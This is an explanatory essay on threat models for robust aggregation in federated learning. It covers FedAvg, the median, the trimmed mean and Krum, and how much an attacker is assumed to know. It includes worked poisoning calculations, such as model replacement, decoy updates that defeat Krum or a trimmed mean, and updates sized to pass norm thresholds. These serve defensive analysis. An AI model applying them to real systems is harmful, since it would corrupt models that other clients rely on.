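# What a colluding attacker is assumed to know when robust aggregation is tested, and why the worst case is assumed

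## Robust aggregation and the parts of a threat model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of mobile phones, where typed messages and photographs make good training material but much of it is too private to collect in a data centre. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the result, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates and sends out an improved model. Banks and hospitals can share a model in the same way, and so can the machines in a single data centre, where papers on distributed computing call the clients workers.

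The server never sees the clients' data, so it has little evidence for telling whether an update is harmful. Its operator can, however, choose the aggregation rule, the function that combines many updates into one. A rule is robust if a bounded number of hostile clients can do only bounded harm. Researchers usually judge such rules against hostile clients that plan their updates together and know the model, the rule and often every honest client's update. Some researchers consider this the right standard, while others doubt that any deployed system will face such attackers.

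### One round of training

At the start of a round the server picks n clients, often at random, and broadcasts the global model to them, which is a long vector of parameters, w. Each client then trains on its own data, starting from w. In the simplest version it computes one gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest; more commonly it takes many small steps and ends with a slightly different model. It uploads its update, written Δₖ for client k, which is either the gradient or the difference between its new model and w. The server puts the n updates through its aggregation rule A and applies the result to the global model:

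w_new = w + η · A(Δ₁, …, Δₙ)

The factor η is the server learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in one round. (If clients send gradients, the server subtracts instead of adding, because gradients point toward higher error.) The next round starts from w_new.

The rule that McMahan and colleagues proposed, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, is a weighted mean:

A(Δ₁, …, Δₙ) = p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₙΔₙ

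Here pₖ is client k's share of the training examples. They average the clients' models rather than the changes, which gives the same result when η = 1 because the shares add up to 1. Most work on robustness simplifies the rule further. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) give every client the same amount of data, so every weight is 1/n and the rule is the plain mean.

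The mean has no defence at all against a client that lies. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero weights λ₁, …, λₙ and adds them up. Let U be any vector the attacker would like the server to adopt, and let the attacker control client n. It sends

Δₙ = (U − λ₁Δ₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Δₙ₋₁) / λₙ

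and when the server forms the weighted sum, the honest terms cancel and U is left. Take ten clients and a model with a single parameter. The nine honest updates sum to 9, so their own average is 1. The attacker wants an average of −5, which means that the ten updates must sum to −50, so it sends −59. The model now moves the wrong way at five times the honest pace. With a million parameters the attacker does the same sum a million times.

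An attacker must know the honest total to hit −5 exactly, but one who doesn't know it could still ruin the model by sending an enormous number. Choosing different weights doesn't help, because the lemma holds for any nonzero weights, and the server would have to know which client is hostile to give it a weight of zero.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust rules therefore weight each update according to how it compares with the others. Suppose the nine honest updates in the example are −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the tenth client again sends −59.

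*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise median together with the trimmed mean. The median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values submitted for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. In the example, the fifth and sixth values are both 1, so the result is 1, and it would still be 1 if the attacker had sent minus a billion instead of −59. With several parameters, the result can be a vector that nobody sent. The coordinate-wise median of (1, 5), (2, 9) and (3, 1), for instance, is (2, 5).

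For the trimmed mean, the server also sorts the values of each parameter, but it discards the k largest and the k smallest and averages the rest. Yin and colleagues state k as a fraction of the clients, while other papers state it as a number. With k = 1, the server drops −59 and 3. The remaining eight values sum to 6, so the result is 0.75. If k is at least the number of hostile clients, every remaining value lies within the range of the honest values. A hostile value above every honest value could remain only if k other hostile values were higher still, which would require at least k + 1 hostile clients. The median also lies within the honest range as long as hostile clients are in the minority.

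Keeping the aggregate within the range of the honest gradients does not stop an attacker from moving the model in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a toy example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two hostile ones, −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1. An honest client sent that value, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest mean, so the step raises the honest clients' average error.

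Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, works on whole vectors. They showed that a simpler rule, which picks the submitted update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, withstands one hostile client but not two. Suppose eight honest clients each send 1, one hostile client sends −98 and its partner sends −10. The average of all ten is then −10, and the average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks −10. The first hostile client sends −98, which won't be selected, only to move the average to its partner's value.

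Krum counts near neighbours only. Let f be the number of hostile clients that the rule is built to tolerate. The score of update i is

s(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 other updates Δⱼ nearest to Δᵢ

and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. In the decoy case, with f = 2, each honest update has six neighbours at distance zero and scores 0, while the update at −10 scores 726. In the earlier example, with n = 10 and f = 1, the sum runs over seven neighbours. An update of 1 has two neighbours at distance 0, four at distance 1 and one at distance 2, so it scores 8. The updates of 0 and 2 score 12, those of −1 and 3 score 32, and −59 scores 24,847. The server adopts 1. Blanchard and colleagues need 2f + 2 < n, among other conditions, for their proof that Krum is resilient.

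Because Krum keeps one update and discards the honest work in the rest, they also suggested MultiKrum, in which the server averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 9 in the example, the server drops only −59 and recovers the honest mean of 1. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners clearly prefer MultiKrum to plain Krum. It also defines the score slightly differently, over the n − f nearest updates including Δᵢ itself, which is one more neighbour than in the 2017 formula.

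### The parts of a threat model

All of these examples involved choices about how many clients the attacker had, whether those clients worked together, and whether the attacker knew the honest total. A threat model is the list of such choices about the attacker. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For robust aggregation, it is useful to divide the threat model more finely, into the attacker's goal, number of clients, power, knowledge, coordination and timing.

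**Goal.** An attacker may want to make the model worse at everything, which is called an untargeted attack, or to make it fail only on chosen inputs, which is called a targeted or backdoor attack. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) studies untargeted attacks and suggests that a firm might use one to make a competitor's model useless. In a backdoor example from the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars so that the model labels a marked car as a bird but otherwise behaves well. The two kinds can overlap, since an untargeted attack that spares a few favoured clients resembles a backdoor. Tests of robust aggregation mostly concern untargeted attacks.

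**Number of hostile clients.** Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker holds fewer than half of the clients. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) makes the same assumption, because a hostile majority could itself define what normal behaviour looks like, and tests with 9 hostile clients out of 25. The limit applies to the clients in each round, not to the whole population. Li and colleagues have every client take part in every round, because a random draw will sometimes contain more hostile clients than honest ones. If a fifth of a very large population is hostile and the server draws ten clients, at least half of the ten will be hostile in about 3% of rounds.

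**Power.** A client that may send anything, through malice or a fault, is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. An attacker with this power can carry out model poisoning, which means writing the update itself without having to train anything. A weaker attacker is limited to data poisoning, in which it tampers with the data on its clients and they then train as usual. It might flip labels, for example by marking every 2 as a 7 in a digit-recognition task. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) uses the function max(x, y) to show why data poisoning is weaker. The gradient of this function with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can make it 50, but a model-poisoning attacker can write 50 into the update. Data poisoning is easier to carry out, though, because the attacker does not have to break into the device's software.

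**Knowledge.** An attacker may know any combination of the global model, the learning rate, the aggregation rule, and the honest clients' data or updates. A partial-knowledge attacker sees only the data, code and models on the clients it controls, which include the current global model in any round for which the server picks one of those clients. A white-box attacker knows the global model, the learning rate and the aggregation rule. An omniscient attacker also sees every honest update before sending its own.

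Papers define the attacker's knowledge differently. In *FedRecover* (2022), "full knowledge" means knowing the data and updates on all clients and the server's aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues use the same phrase for knowing only the honest clients' data and models, and treat knowledge of the rule separately. Shejwalkar and colleagues use "whitebox" to mean access to the global model's parameters and outputs, and they also assume that the attacker knows the rule. So a result against a "full-knowledge" attacker in one paper may not apply to a "full-knowledge" attacker in another.

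**Coordination.** *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes clients that cannot coordinate, clients that coordinate within a round, like the decoy and its partner above, and clients that coordinate across rounds, with past participants helping future ones. Colluding clients share information and choose their updates jointly, so collusion also affects what the attacker knows. Shejwalkar and colleagues, for example, let compromised clients exchange their local data and updates. A single client can do damage without colluding. In a ten-client experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum selected the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 rounds, which was enough to achieve the client's targeted goal while the global model still performed well.

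**Timing.** An offline attacker poisons its clients once, before training starts, and the effect may fade. An online attacker adapts in every round when the server selects one of its clients, which may be a single round on a network of phones or every round among a few dozen banks. The order of moves within a round also matters, because an attacker can fit its update to the honest ones only if it sees them before sending its own.

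The dispute about the worst case is mainly about attackers' knowledge and coordination. The other four parts of the threat model matter to it when they change how much attackers gain from knowing more or acting together. The earliest work on Krum did not separate knowledge from coordination. Blanchard and colleagues assumed in a single sentence that hostile clients know the aggregation rule and the honest clients' vectors, and that they can collaborate.

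### What even the strongest attacker cannot do

Threat models normally assume that even an omniscient attacker does not control the server. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server and remark that its operator could replicate it to remove the single point of failure. *FedRecover* and *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) make the same assumption, as do Shome and Eiers. No aggregation rule can stop an attacker who controls the server, because that attacker can ignore the rule. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* leaves defence against this attacker to other tools, such as cryptographic proofs that the server has done its computation correctly. The assumption also limits which attackers fit the standard model. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone able to control a tenth or more of an app's clients, such as an insider at the company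 that makes it, could probably take over the training server too.

The attacker may read what honest clients send but cannot alter it. In the algorithm that Yin and colleagues analyse, the Byzantine machines may know the whole system, collude and send arbitrary messages, but each normal machine sends the gradient it computed. Without this limit, the number f would mean little, because an attacker who could rewrite an honest client's update would in effect control that client too.

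## What the full-knowledge attacker knows and what each item gives it

"Full knowledge" covers several separate items. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker the global model, the learning rate and the aggregation rule, and calls this white-box knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues add the honest clients' vectors. Neither list includes the number of updates the server combines, the random choices it makes or the data it uses to check updates, although an attacker can exploit all of these. Some items that help an attacker greatly against one rule are almost useless against another.

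### The global model

An attacker without the global model can do little more than send noise. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues tested such an attack in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), with every hostile client drawing its update at random with a variance of 200. When a fifth of the clients were hostile, the noise raised the error rate of plain averaging on handwritten digits from 5% to 90%, but the error rate of the trimmed mean stayed at 6%.

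The attacker needs w to aim an attack, because the honest clients all start from it. With w and some ordinary data, the attacker can train as they do and estimate roughly what they will send. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) gives each hostile client such data, the clean dataset it held before the attacker took it over. The attacker can then work against the estimated direction. The attacks of Fang and colleagues (2019) try to push the global model as far as possible in the opposite direction from the one it would have taken without them.

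In federated learning, the attacker gets this item with almost no effort, because the server sends w to every client it picks. Two successive models give the attacker more information than one, because the difference between them is η times the combined update. Under the plain mean, an attacker who knows n and η can use that difference to recover last round's honest total. In the earlier example of ten clients, nine honest updates sum to 9 and the attacker sends −59, so the average is −5. If η is 0.5, the model moves by −2.5. The attacker multiplies −2.5 by 10/0.5 to get −50, then subtracts its own −59 to get the honest total of 9.

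That total arrives one round late and doesn't reveal the individual updates, but it is a fair forecast if honest updates change slowly. Encrypting the individual updates does not prevent the calculation. Choi and colleagues' system hides each client's update from the server, but everyone still learns the new global model after each round, and the system's guarantees don't cover what people can infer from that model.

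### The learning rate and the number of updates

Suppose the attacker wants the next global model to be some particular model X, for instance one with a backdoor. Under the plain mean the server computes

w_new = w + (η/n)(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)

The attacker controls client n and sends

Δₙ = (n/η)(X − w)

The server's factor η/n cancels the attacker's factor n/η, which leaves

w_new = X + (η/n)(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ₋₁)

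Late in training the honest updates are small, so the last term is close to zero and the server ends up with X. This is called model replacement. García-Márquez and colleagues also assume that the honest clients have nearly converged when they derive it.

With n = 10 and η = 0.5, the factor n/η is 20. Suppose the model has one parameter, currently 2, and the attacker wants it to be 6. The attacker sends 20 × 4 = 80, the server multiplies this by 0.5/10, and the parameter moves by 4 to 6. If the attacker wrongly assumes η = 1, it uses a factor of 10 and sends 40, so the parameter only reaches 4, halfway to the target. If it assumes η = 0.5 when the true rate is 1, the parameter overshoots to 10.

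The learning rate can also change during training. In the experiments in *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025), it falls from 0.05 to 0.005 after two thirds of the rounds. If the server used a plain mean, an attacker who missed that change would move the model only a tenth of the intended distance in each remaining round.

The formula needs n as well as η. García-Márquez and colleagues do not list n among the things their attacker knows, though the attacker cannot do the scaling they allow without it. Here n is the number of updates in the average, which is easy to confuse with the number of clients in the system. They divide three of their four datasets among 200 clients and use 75 clients in each round. With a single server and η = 1, the right scaling factor is 75, and an attacker who used 200 would scale its update by about 2.7 times the right amount. If a system first averages updates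 within subgroups of clients, n is the size of the subgroup.

Blanchard and colleagues avoid the difficulty by having the server treat a missing vector as zero, which keeps n fixed. If a server instead averages only the vectors that arrive, n changes whenever a client drops out.

The same problem arises in networks without a server. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) studies clients that exchange models directly with their neighbours. By default, each of 20 clients has ten neighbours and gives equal weight to its own model and to its neighbours' combined model. If it combines the neighbours' models by averaging, each has a weight of 0.5/10, so the replacement factor is again 20. But the attacker does not know the communication graph, so it does not know in advance how many models its neighbour is averaging.

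An attacker who knows neither number can still measure their ratio, which is all it needs. In the ten-client example with η = 0.5, it could send 1,000 in one round, though that update would be very conspicuous. The model would move by 0.05 × (1,000 + 9) = 50.45, and the attacker would infer a factor of 19.8 instead of 20.

Against the median or Krum, η is mostly not useful in this way, because enlarging an update gains nothing once it lies far beyond the honest ones. The number of clients, n, is still useful. In the Little Is Enough attack, as *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the hostile clients take the mean of their own updates and shift every parameter by z standard deviations. They calculate z from the numbers of honest and hostile clients, so an attacker with the wrong n will shift too far or not far enough.

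### The aggregation rule and its settings

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can work out what kind of false update will succeed. In *Fall of Empires*, for example, hostile workers send −εg, where g is the true gradient and ε is a positive number they choose. Against the coordinate-wise median they need a large ε, which puts their values beyond all the honest ones. Against Krum they need a small ε, because a large one would put their updates far from every honest update and give them very poor scores. A small reversed update is close enough to the honest ones for Krum to select it, but it still points the wrong way.

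An attacker who prepared for the wrong aggregation rule would lose most of the attack's effect. With the three honest gradients −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 from the earlier example, two hostile values far below −0.1 lower the median to −0.1, while two hostile values of −0.01 (the result of ε = 0.1) lower it only to −0.01.

Rules also differ in how they treat clients that agree with one another. Under Krum, identical hostile updates improve each other's scores, since each has the others as neighbours at distance zero. Ergisi and colleagues designed their rule to penalize this. The server weights each client by the product of two scores, one for being close to other clients and one for the spread among the f updates nearest to it (its own included). If f hostile clients send the same vector, the spread is zero and so is their weight. An attacker who knows about the second score will, unlike one who expects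 Krum, at least add small differences between its updates.

The attacker benefits from knowing a rule's settings as well as its name. If it knows the k of a trimmed mean, it knows that it needs k + 1 hostile clients. Suppose eight honest clients send 1 and two hostile ones send −59. With k = 2, the server drops both hostile values and the result is 1. With k = 1, it drops only one of them, and the remaining eight values average −6.5.

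Other defences reject any update whose length exceeds a threshold. In one version that Choi and colleagues test, the server sets the threshold at a constant times the median length of the previous round's updates and broadcasts it so that each client can prove that its own update passes. The attacker therefore knows the threshold. If honest updates have a length of about 1 and the threshold is 2, the attacker can send a harmful vector of length 1.99. An attacker who had to guess might send 1, using only half the allowed length, or send 3 and have the update rejected.

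An attacker who does not know the aggregation rule can guess one and design an attack against it, hoping the attack also works against the real rule. Fang and colleagues (2019) did this with varying success.

### The honest updates

In the model-replacement example, the attacker sent 80 and assumed the honest updates were negligible. If the nine honest updates sum to 9, the parameter becomes 6.45 instead of the intended 6. An attacker who can see those updates sends 80 − 9 = 71 and gets exactly 6. This is the cancellation in Blanchard and colleagues' lemma.

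Knowing the exact honest updates helps an attacker little against the mean, though. The attacker in the earlier example wants an average of −5 from ten clients. Suppose the nine honest updates are independent, each with an expected value of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the attacker knows only the expected value. It assumes a total of 9 and sends −59. The true total has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √9 = 0.6, so the average misses −5 by about 0.6/10 = 0.06, which is 1% of the intended shift of 6. With 99 honest clients, the miss would be about 0.02.

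A more realistic attacker doesn't know the expected value either and must estimate it. If it trains one client cleanly and uses the result as its estimate, its typical miss grows to about 0.19, which is still only 3% of the shift.

Rules based on distances are less forgiving because they have thresholds. With seven clients and f = 2, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. Suppose the five honest updates are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. If the two hostile clients both send 0.4, the honest update of 0.6 has two hostile neighbours and one honest neighbour, each at a squared distance of 0.04. Its score of 0.12 is the lowest, so the server adopts 0.6 although the honest mean is 1.0. If the hostile clients push further and send 0.2, the score for the 0.6 update rises to 0.36. The updates of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 now tie for the lowest score at 0.24,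 so the server takes one of those, and the attack loses most or all of its effect.

If the honest mean stays at 1.0 but the spread is halved, the honest updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The hostile pair at 0.4, which worked before, is now too far away to lower any honest update's score, and the server adopts 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. If the server used the plain mean, the pair would have the same effect in both cases. To attack Krum, the attacker therefore has to know where the individual honest updates lie, not just their mean.

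The median depends on rank, so the benefit of seeing honest updates is less obvious. The strongest attack is to send values beyond all the honest ones on one side, which an attacker can do without seeing them. The effect depends on how spread out the honest updates are. *Fall of Empires* considers the case with one more honest client than hostile ones. If all hostile values are below the honest ones, the median is the lowest honest value, which on average lies at least σ/√(h − 1) below the true gradient, where h is the number of honest clients and σ is the standard deviation of their updates. With five honest clients, four hostile ones and σ = 0.2, this bound is 0.1. If the true gradient is positive but smaller than 0.1, the median has the wrong sign on average. Gradients shrink as training converges while the noise remains, so this condition eventually holds.

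But the attacker must pick the right side, and the sign of a gradient is hardest to guess when the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the gradient is 0.05 and the four hostile clients average clean updates computed from their own data. This average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so if the noise is normally distributed, the average has the wrong sign about 31% of the time. The attacker must guess again for every parameter. An omniscient attacker knows the sign of the honest average and can calculate in advance the median that pushing down or up would produce.

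An attacker who knows the honest clients' data can predict their updates before the clients send them, but only approximately, because clients usually train on randomly drawn batches. Choi and colleagues list the honest clients' local randomness as a separate item among the things their attacker does not know.

### The server's random choices

Blanchard and colleagues' server aggregates the n vectors with a deterministic rule and breaks ties by choosing the client with the smallest identifier. An attacker who knows the rule and the honest updates can therefore run the aggregation itself, try thousands of candidate updates and send the most damaging one that the rule accepts. If the server made a random choice after the updates came in, the attacker could only work out what would happen on average.

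A server also makes random choices before aggregation, such as which clients to include in a round. An attacker who could predict this selection might behave well until a round in which it controlled a majority of the selected clients.

In Choi and colleagues' system, a group of computing nodes replaces the server and works on encrypted shares of the updates. For each client, the nodes randomly draw a committee of other clients and test the client's update on the committee members' data. With ten hostile clients, each committee has 21 members, enough for an honest majority. The nodes drop the five highest and five lowest scores and average the other eleven. An attacker who knew the committees could submit its most harmful update through the hostile client with the most accomplices on its committee. All the nodes hold the key used to draw the committees, so an attacker could learn the committees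 by corrupting a single node.

A server may also keep something secret that is not random. Fang and colleagues (2025) let their attacker know the rule and every client's update, but not the synthetic updates that the server adds before aggregating, because they reason that the attacker cannot break into the server. The attacker can compute the synthetic updates without breaking in, since every step in making them is deterministic and uses only what the attacker already has. For each parameter, the server notes the largest and smallest submitted values, which give two extreme vectors. It scores every update by its distance to the nearer extreme, selects the update with the highest score and adds copies of it, by default half as many as there are clients.

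The attacker can do more than predict the copies. Let eight honest clients send 1, a decoy send −99 and its partner send −49. The honest updates and the decoy are themselves the extremes and score 0, while the partner, 50 away from both, has the highest score. The server adds five copies of −49. If it then applies the trimmed mean with k = 2, the setting Fang and colleagues would use for two hostile clients, it drops −99, one −49 and two of the honest values. The remaining eleven average −21.7. Without the synthetic updates, the trimmed mean would have dropped both hostile values and returned 1. (The median of all fifteen values is still 1, though seven of them are now on the attacker's side.)

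This calculation uses a single parameter rather than a trained model, but a decoy and partner that shift every parameter together would produce the same scores. The paper's convergence proof does not rule out this attack, because the proof assumes that the server makes its synthetic updates from its own clean data. The attacker needs to know the rule and control two clients, but it does not need to see the honest updates precisely.

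### The server's validation data

Fang and colleagues (2019) propose two defences in which the server tests updates on a validation dataset and removes those that most increase the global model's error rate or its loss. An attacker who holds the same dataset can run the test in advance and send the most harmful update that passes.

Choi and colleagues compare their system with defences that rely on a public validation set, for which they reserve 10,000 training examples. In one of these defences, the server computes a reference update from the public data and accepts only updates whose distance from it is within a constant λ times its length. Since the data are public, anyone can compute the reference and the allowed distance. If the reference is 1 and λ is 1.5, the server accepts anything between −0.5 and 2.5, so an attacker can send −0.49, which points the wrong way but is still accepted.

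An attacker can also exploit what a validation set doesn't test. García-Márquez and colleagues' system chooses between candidate models by their performance on validation data. One of their attacks plants a backdoor that responds to a white box in the bottom right corner of an image. Ordinary validation images have no such box, so a model with the backdoor can score as well as a clean one, and an attacker who has the images can confirm this in advance.

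The committees in Choi and colleagues' system use clients' private data instead, so the attacker cannot see most of the validation data, though hostile clients contribute some of it. To be safe, Choi and colleagues let the attacker directly set the scores that its own clients' data produce, at 1 for accomplices and −1 for everyone else. They prove that no other manipulation of the validation data would serve the attacker better, but concede that a real attacker might not find data that produce such scores. This assumption gives the attacker extra power more than extra knowledge, though the two can be hard to separate.

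### Eight definitions of the attacker's knowledge

The labels that papers put on these bundles are a poor guide to their contents. The table covers eight papers, from 2017 to 2026.

| Paper | Its label | Knows the rule? | Sees honest updates? | Other stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues (2017) | Full knowledge | Yes | Yes | Hostile workers can collaborate |
| Fang and colleagues (2019) | Full knowledge | Either way; treated separately | Yes | Also has the honest clients' data |
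| Choi and colleagues (2025) | Gray-box | Yes | No | Knows all protocols and parameters, but not honest clients' data or local randomness |
| Fang and colleagues (2025) | Worst-case but realistic | Yes | Yes | Cannot access the server's synthetic updates |
| Ergisi and colleagues (2025) | Strongest | Yes | Yes | Full knowledge of the learning process; collusion |
| Mármol Campos and colleagues (2025) | Whitebox | No | No | Hostile clients can share their updates |
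| Bouchiha and colleagues (2026) | Full knowledge | Yes, that of the compromised clients | Only those of neighbours | Has compromised clients' data and settings; does not know the communication graph |
| García-Márquez and colleagues (2026) | White-box | Yes | Not listed | Knows the global model and learning rate; collusion within a subgroup |

Choi and colleagues' gray-box attacker knows more than Mármol Campos and colleagues' whitebox attacker, who sees neither the honest updates nor the aggregation rule. Mármol Campos and colleagues apply "whitebox" only to the models that clients produce in each round, and leave knowledge of the rule to future work. García-Márquez and colleagues' white-box attacker is close to Choi and colleagues' gray-box one. Bouchiha and colleagues use "full knowledge" differently, applying it to the data, rules and settings of the clients that the attacker already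 controls.

Their attacker is stronger than this suggests, because it also sees its neighbours' models. In their default network, three of the 20 clients are hostile and each has ten neighbours. If the three pool what they receive, they will on average see the models of about nine in ten honest clients. To use those models in the same round, the attackers would still have to wait for them before sending their own.

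The name of an attack also doesn't establish what the attacker knows. In Fang and colleagues' (2025) version of Min-Max, the hostile update must be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other, so the attacker has to see the honest updates. Mármol Campos and colleagues describe a Min-Max attack in which the hostile clients use the average and spread of their own updates, which is all that the paper's threat model allows. In Mimic, another of their attacks, every hostile client copies one benign client's update, but the same threat model doesn't let the hostile clients see that update.

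## The case for assuming the worst

Researchers who assume an attacker has full knowledge rarely claim that real attackers do. They justify the assumption in several ways, and each justification covers some items of knowledge better than others. For example, Fang and colleagues (2025) call their attacker "worst-case but realistic" because the operator may publish the aggregation rule and the attacker may eavesdrop on the links that carry the honest clients' updates. An operator could counter the eavesdropping by encrypting the links, but that would not keep the rule secret.

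### Designs do not stay secret

The oldest argument comes from military ciphers. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves for an unlimited time. One was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Another was that the correspondents could change the key at will. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, code books and machines, not the key. If too many people hold such equipment, he argued, any battle one of them fights in may compromise the system, even if nobody is corrupt. He accepted that many ingenious schemes would work for a brief exchange between a few people.

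Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, reads the principle as a rule for any security system, not just ciphers. On this reading, every secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) built the assumption into a mathematical theory. The enemy knows every transformation the cipher can apply and the probability of each key, but not which key is in use. Shannon expected the objection that this is unrealistic. He answered that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system. He also thought the assumption weaker than it looks, because uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. For example, an enemy who doesn't know which of three types of cipher produced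 a message can give each type a probability and treat the type as the first part of the key.

An attacker who is unsure whether a server uses the median or Krum can reason in the same way. Suppose that an update far from the honest ones lowers the model's accuracy by 20 points under the median and not at all under Krum, while an update close to them lowers it by 2 points under the median and 15 under Krum. If the attacker thinks the two rules are equally likely, it sends the distant update, which lowers accuracy by an expected 10 points, compared with 8.5 for the close one. If the server in fact uses Krum, the attacker sees that the attack failed when the server next picks one of the attacker's clients and sends it the new global model. The attacker then switches to the close update. If the rule stays the same for thousands of rounds, the attacker has many chances to learn in this way.

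This supports assuming that the attacker knows the rule, its settings, the learning rate and the number of updates. Kerckhoffs's own reason applies less directly, because the rule runs on the server and the clients don't need a copy. An attacker would have to learn the rule from the operator's staff or publications, or by probing.

### What plays the part of the key

Kerckhoffs and Shannon both assume that the enemy knows the system but not the key. Shannon remarked that a system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy can apply the inverse of its one transformation. A deterministic aggregation rule likewise leaves an omniscient attacker nothing to guess. With a randomised rule, the attacker still has to guess the random choices, which are the closest thing to a key.

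In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out which secrets a defender may reasonably rely on. They study adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, but they let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector added to every output doesn't qualify, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

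The same two tests can be put to the possible secrets in robust aggregation:

| Possible secret | Can the server replace it? | Can a participating client work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule and settings | Yes, but the new rule must be as robust as the old one | Often, by sending test updates and watching the next global model |
| Server learning rate | Yes, but this also changes how the model trains | Under the plain mean, it can measure the ratio η/n |
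| Honest updates | New ones arrive every round | Under the plain mean, only their total, one round late |
| Random choices made after the updates arrive | The server makes new ones every round | Not before they take effect, if the random numbers are unpredictable |

By these tests, honest updates are more like a key than a design. They don't have to stay secret for months, and a leak in one round at most helps the attacker predict the next round's updates. So the fragility of secret designs is not a reason to assume that the attacker sees honest updates.

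*Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a study of backdoors in federated learning, cites the design of cryptographic schemes when it gives its attacker the aggregation rule, the rule's exact parameters and every benign update. The analogy covers the rule and its parameters. Cryptographers do not give the enemy the key as well, so the benign updates need a different argument. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) stops roughly where the analogy does. Its attackers may know the learning task and the training procedure and may share information, but its threat model does not grant them sight of the honest clients' weights. (It also considers a corrupted aggregator, which would receive those weights in plain text.)

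### Guarantees against every behaviour

The argument for letting the attacker see honest updates has a different origin, in research on computers that must keep working when some parts fail. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors. The loyal generals follow an algorithm that must work whatever the traitors do.

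In "The Byzantine Generals Problem", Lamport and colleagues require that a small number of traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They don't define a bad plan, but they give the example of a majority vote between attack and retreat. A few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither plan is bad. The median limits the effect of a few false numbers in much the same way.

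The problem is hard because a traitor can tell different generals different things. Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack, but one lieutenant is a traitor and tells the other that the order was to retreat. The loyal lieutenant hears what he would hear if the commander were the traitor and had sent two different orders, so he can't tell whom to obey. When traitors can alter messages in this way, no algorithm works unless more than two thirds of the generals are loyal.

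A reliable server removes this difficulty because it receives one vector from each client and sends everyone the same model. The difficulty returns when clients exchange updates without a server. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), for example, attackers can send different updates to different honest clients in the same round.

The Byzantine generals problem needs no assumption about what the traitors know. A traitor who knows nothing could by luck send the same message that one who knows everything would choose, so an algorithm that works whatever the traitors send also works whatever they know. In machine learning, an attacker's knowledge can matter because honest updates are random and the guarantees concern averages. An attacker who guesses may happen to send the worst possible message in one round, but not in every round.

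Blanchard and colleagues therefore had to deal with the attacker's knowledge explicitly when they defined what a robust rule must achieve. Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the gradients that n honest clients would send. They are independent random vectors drawn from the same distribution as a vector G, whose mean is the true gradient g. Let B₁, …, B_f be any random vectors, "possibly dependent on" the honest ones. Put the B's in place of any f of the V's, and let F be the output of the aggregation rule. For an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, the rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if

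(i) ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0

(ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E[‖F‖ʳ] is at most a linear combination of products of moments of ‖G‖, where the orders of the moments in each product add up to r.

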